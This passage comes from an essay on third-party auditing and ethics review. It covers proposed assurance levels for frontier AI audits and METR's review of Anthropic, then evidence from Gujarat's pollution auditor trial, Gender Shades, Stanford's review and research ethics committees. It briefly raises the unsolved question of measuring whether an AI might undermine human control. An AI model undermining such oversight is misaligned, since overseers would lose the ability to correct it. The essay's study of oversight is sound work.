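The paper has more than 40 authors, some from METR and others from organisations such as UL Solutions, which earns money from testing and certification. They recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. Such a body would put pressure on the authors' own organisations as well as on the developers.

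Brundage and colleagues also want audit reports to state how much assurance they provide, using four levels.

| Level | What the audit offers | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Findings mainly about particular systems, with heavy reliance on the company's information | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum |
| 2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's word and a view of the whole organisation | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
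| 3 | Fewer assumptions and a fuller examination of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A scale like this would let readers quickly compare two favourable reports. Even the second level would not rule out that a company had deceived its auditors about something important. METR's November assessment had some features of that level, such as the amount of private data it used, but it dealt with one question and did not assess Anthropic's safety as a whole. The Accord does not require the companies to reach any particular level.

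The level would also need an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to list the conditions under which each finding holds. The finding would lapse when those conditions change, and a new model or a serious incident would prompt another review.

### Who reads the report and who can act on it

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary or a redacted version. Anthropic's redactions would be easier to accept if a regulator had read the redacted text. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. The deadlines announced in December do not require anyone to publish an audit.

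Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, has a deeper objection to building the system around confidential audits. An audit needs settled criteria, but researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make structured claims about this risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. If the evidence stays private, other researchers cannot help develop better methods, and standards will depend on the judgement of the few people with access.

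Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that openness alone cannot solve the problem, because some details would help attackers or competitors and most readers could not interpret them. This is a strong argument for keeping an auditor's description of a security flaw confidential. It is weaker for the data behind METR's estimate of research speed, because even the experts who saw the data disagreed about what it meant, and publishing more of it might have let others find an error.

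Nobody outside the companies can use the Accord to stop a release. An auditor can object and METR can publish an alarming conclusion, but the company or its board decides how to respond. Basu notes that the Accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stronger rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

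A law requiring audits could also go wrong. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, ignore the harms that affect people most or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as an example of rules that seem too narrow to change what employers do.

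The levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would not prevent this by themselves, because an auditor can examine the wrong question thoroughly. Their paper addresses the problem separately, by proposing that audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic mostly concerned catastrophes and loss of control. A parent who wanted to know whether a chatbot was safe for a teenager would learn very little from them, however good METR's access was.

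## Controlled studies of whether review changes behaviour

METR's criticism may have made Anthropic more careful about its risk reports, but nobody can observe what Anthropic would have written without it. The other cases have the same problem. Axon, for example, might have kept face recognition off its cameras for years even without its ethics board.

Penn Medicine's *The Problem* says evidence about research ethics committees is scarce partly because it is harder to evaluate how they prevent harm than to record harm that has occurred. For example, a patient may never know that a committee kept them out of a dangerous trial.

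Comparing many organisations does not solve this problem, because careful ones may seek more review. Suppose that 5% of product launches at careful companies lead to a serious incident, compared with 20% at careless ones, and that reviews make no difference to either figure. If 80 of 100 careful launches and 20 of 100 careless ones are reviewed, 8% of the reviewed launches will lead to an incident, compared with 17% of the others, so review will seem to halve the risk. The study that linked missing validation to recalls of medical devices could not rule out this explanation. Review could also look harmful, since companies such as Microsoft commission reviews when they are already in trouble.

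Assigning reviews by lottery removes both problems, because the reviewed and unreviewed groups will have similar proportions of careful and careless organisations. Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must then come from the review.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest experiment of this kind took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court has required highly polluting factories to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, the board could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

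These safeguards did not appear to be working. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to run a two-year trial of a different system, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

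Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

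Near the end of the trial, the engineers also made surprise visits to some plants in the old system. The table combines the study's estimates of the share of readings within the legal limits.

| System | According to the auditors | According to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% |
| New | 67% | 62% |

Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old system and about 5% under the new one. The researchers compared two groups of plants over the same period, so a general change in Gujarat's industry could not explain the difference.

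The false readings also followed a pattern. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors in the old system placed 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19% of readings in that range, which suggests that the pattern didn't come from plants cleaning up just enough to pass. Auditors had apparently chosen figures low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

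Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at plants in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

### Whether the plants became cleaner

Reports were more honest under the new system, and factories also polluted less. The researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants about six months after the last audits. Among plants that were not also in a separate experiment on inspections, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a reduction of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, which is twice the legal limit.

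Air pollution fell by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the share of readings within the limits rose by about three percentage points. Both changes could easily be due to chance. Average pollution fell mainly because the dirtiest plants polluted less.

The board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a reading up to 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of its responses were the most severe penalties (a closure notice or an order to cut off the plant's power). Above ten times the limit, more than 70% were, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The average is also sensitive to a few extreme plants. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

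Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, an estimate that rests mostly on assumptions about the harm pollution does. They tested the four changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. The effects might fade over a longer period if auditors and engineers learned to collude.

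### What would carry over to AI audits

The conflict of interest in Gujarat also exists in New York's hiring audits and under the White House Accord. A public authority could assign AI auditors by lottery and pay them from fees it collects from every company. It could also have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the software.

An agreed measurement like Gujarat's would be harder to establish for frontier AI. Gujarat's limit for dust and soot was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar readings. New York's impact ratio comes close to this, because anyone with the data can recalculate it. But researchers have no settled way to measure whether a frontier model might undermine human control. If an authority paid auditors for matching a second team's judgement on that question, both teams would have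 a reason to use the most conventional method, even if it was a poor one.

The trial also depended on a regulator that acted on bad results. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off power or water to about 10% of the plants. New York has no penalty for a low impact ratio, so more honest audits there might change behaviour as little as they did at the plants just over the limit.

Another obstacle is that only six companies signed the Accord. If a lottery gave three of them a new kind of audit, and all three then did better than the other three, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. Rotating auditors every year would also be wasteful when each needs months to understand a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields such as finance, where an auditor must first learn the client's books.

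A large company could more easily run a trial on its own products. When Meta began automating its risk assessments, it could have randomly assigned changes to human reviewers or the automated system, then compared the complaints and faults that followed. It would have had to exclude clearly dangerous changes, but a company that makes thousands of changes a year would still have had plenty to compare.

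### Companies named in the Gender Shades audit

The best-known evidence that an AI audit changed products comes from face analysis. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) that guessed from a photograph whether someone was a man or a woman. They used pictures of members of parliament, which had a much more even mix of sexes and skin tones than the usual test sets. They sent the companies the results in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018 in their study, *Gender Shades*.

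*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Error, May 2017 | Error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
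| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

Darker-skinned women had the highest error rate in all five products in 2018, but they had also gained most from the changes at the three named companies. The companies' responses also suggest that the audit had an effect. All three released new versions within about six months of receiving the results, and Microsoft and IBM mentioned the study in their announcements.

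The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is much weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested their software in 2017, and they might have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The researchers also did not choose the companies at random. They added Amazon after learning that police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit. Even with random selection, the three named companies would have had the three lowest error rates one time in ten by chance.

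Some of the improvement may already have been under way. IBM released its new version only 66 days after receiving the results, so it may have worked quickly or may have nearly finished the update already. The companies could also have tuned their products to the kind of photographs used in the test. They did not have the researchers' photographs, but the published study explained how to build a similar set.

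IBM's own figures show why someone else should repeat the measurement. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only cases where its software was at least 99% confident.

A company can also fix the fault that an audit measured and leave related faults in place. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Attempts to fix a bias can also create new problems, as when IBM assembled a more varied set of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

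If naming companies did cause the improvement, competition may have been part of the reason, because each company could see its rivals in the same table. New York's employers publish their ratios on separate websites, where few customers or applicants would compare them.

### Stanford's hold over research funding

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, reviews projects before researchers have built anything. Applicants for grants from the university's AI institute must describe the risks their project poses to society and how its design will reduce them. A panel of academics from fields such as medicine, philosophy and computer science responds, and the institute does not release the money until the process is complete. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

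Ordinary research ethics committees would miss many of these risks because, under US federal rules, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) covers the review's first 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. The panel asked for a further response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. One team, which planned to build an AI tutor, committed to designing it for classrooms with a teacher present. Another was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. After two rounds of discussion, that team promised to explain the privacy protections in all its papers. These explanations might influence other engineers, but they would not stop an employer from misusing the sensors.

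Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers with small grants but did not count how many proposals changed. Of those who replied, 58% said that the review had influenced the design of their project. The replies covered 23 of the 35 projects, so the share across all 35 could be anywhere from about 38%, if the review influenced none of the other 12, to about 72%, if it influenced all of them.

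Interviews with 16 researchers suggested a more modest effect. Four could name a specific change, and one of these had reconsidered the project's main research question. Six expected the review to affect their work later, and five saw no effect. The last said the panel's advice might have made a difference, but it concerned data the team had already collected.

In 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised issues that the applicants had not mentioned. It is harder to tell whether the review changed the researchers' conduct. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know how the researchers had approached ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied because of the review. The study had no comparison group, so some of the 58% might have made similar changes after talking to a colleague.

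By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants. The organisers listed the most common risks, such as bias, which arose in 80% of projects, but did not report whether the finished projects were any safer.

Stanford could have used a lottery to decide which projects the panel reviewed. Suppose that a quarter of projects would improve their designs without the panel's help, and half would do so with it. A trial with about 55 projects in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and Stanford has reviewed more than enough projects to run one. Researchers whose projects were left out would be no worse off than colleagues at the many universities with no such review, though leaving them out may seem irresponsible.

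### Ethics flags at an AI conference

Reviewers at AI conferences usually see a project only when it is nearly finished. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), they can flag a paper for ethical concerns such as privacy or discrimination. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) examined what happened to flagged papers that were not accepted. They found later public versions of 446 of the 1,857 such papers from 2022 to 2026.

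In 217 of the 446 cases, the authors had made no visible change related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of possible harms. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 (17%), for example by removing information that identified people or introducing a consent process.

These discouraging figures do not measure the effect of a flag. Some of the 76 teams might have made the same changes without one, which would make the effect smaller than 17%. The effect could also be larger, because the study could not count authors who gave up a project because of a flag, and it left out accepted papers, whose authors may have made changes to get them accepted. Some flags may also have been mistaken, in which case the authors were right not to change their methods.

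Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions once the conference had rejected the paper. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so new reviewers elsewhere might miss it. The researchers recommend that authors disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit, and that conferences review ethics before data collection is over. Stanford's process already reviews ethics that early, and its panel keeps its influence until the money is released.

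The researchers also interviewed three of the 25 authors they had invited. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". Three people cannot represent a field, but an author who thinks a decision was mostly luck has little reason to redesign a study because of it.

### Whether research ethics committees protect people

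Research ethics committees have existed for much longer than AI reviews, so there has been more time to study whether they protect participants. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015) searched for such evidence in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* and found 198 studies of ethics review published up to March 2014, none of which was a controlled trial, randomised or not.

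Most of the studies examined how the committees operated, such as how many days approval took, how often members met and whether different committees reached the same decision. One counted the sheets of paper the process used. Only seven of the 198 studies examined the people who took part in research.

Christine Grady, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, reached a similar conclusion in an earlier review. In CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*, she said that none of 45 studies had tried to measure the effectiveness of institutional review boards (IRBs), the American version of these committees. Accreditation does not provide that evidence either. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working*, point out that audits mostly check committees' structure and procedures, so a committee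 could pass without anyone knowing whether it protected participants better.

Progress since then has been slow. In 2020 Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, described an analysis of the tools for assessing committees and concluded that meaningful measures of outcomes still needed work. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office called for action to examine the committees' effectiveness in the title of a report listed in Penn Medicine's *Resources*.

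The lack of trials is not evidence that the committees fail. They may do much of their good before they meet, because researchers who expect a review may never propose a reckless study. A trial that compared review with no review would be illegal in many countries, and most people would consider it unethical. Researchers could still randomly assign studies to one of two kinds of review.

Serious harm to participants may be too rare for a trial of ethics review to measure. If it affected one participant in 1,000 under the usual process, and a better process halved that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. In practice it would need more, because people in the same study share the same risks. A smaller trial could test whether participants understood the risks they had agreed to. Misunderstandings are probably common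 enough to measure in a few hundred people, and they matter more to participants than how many days the committee took to review the study.
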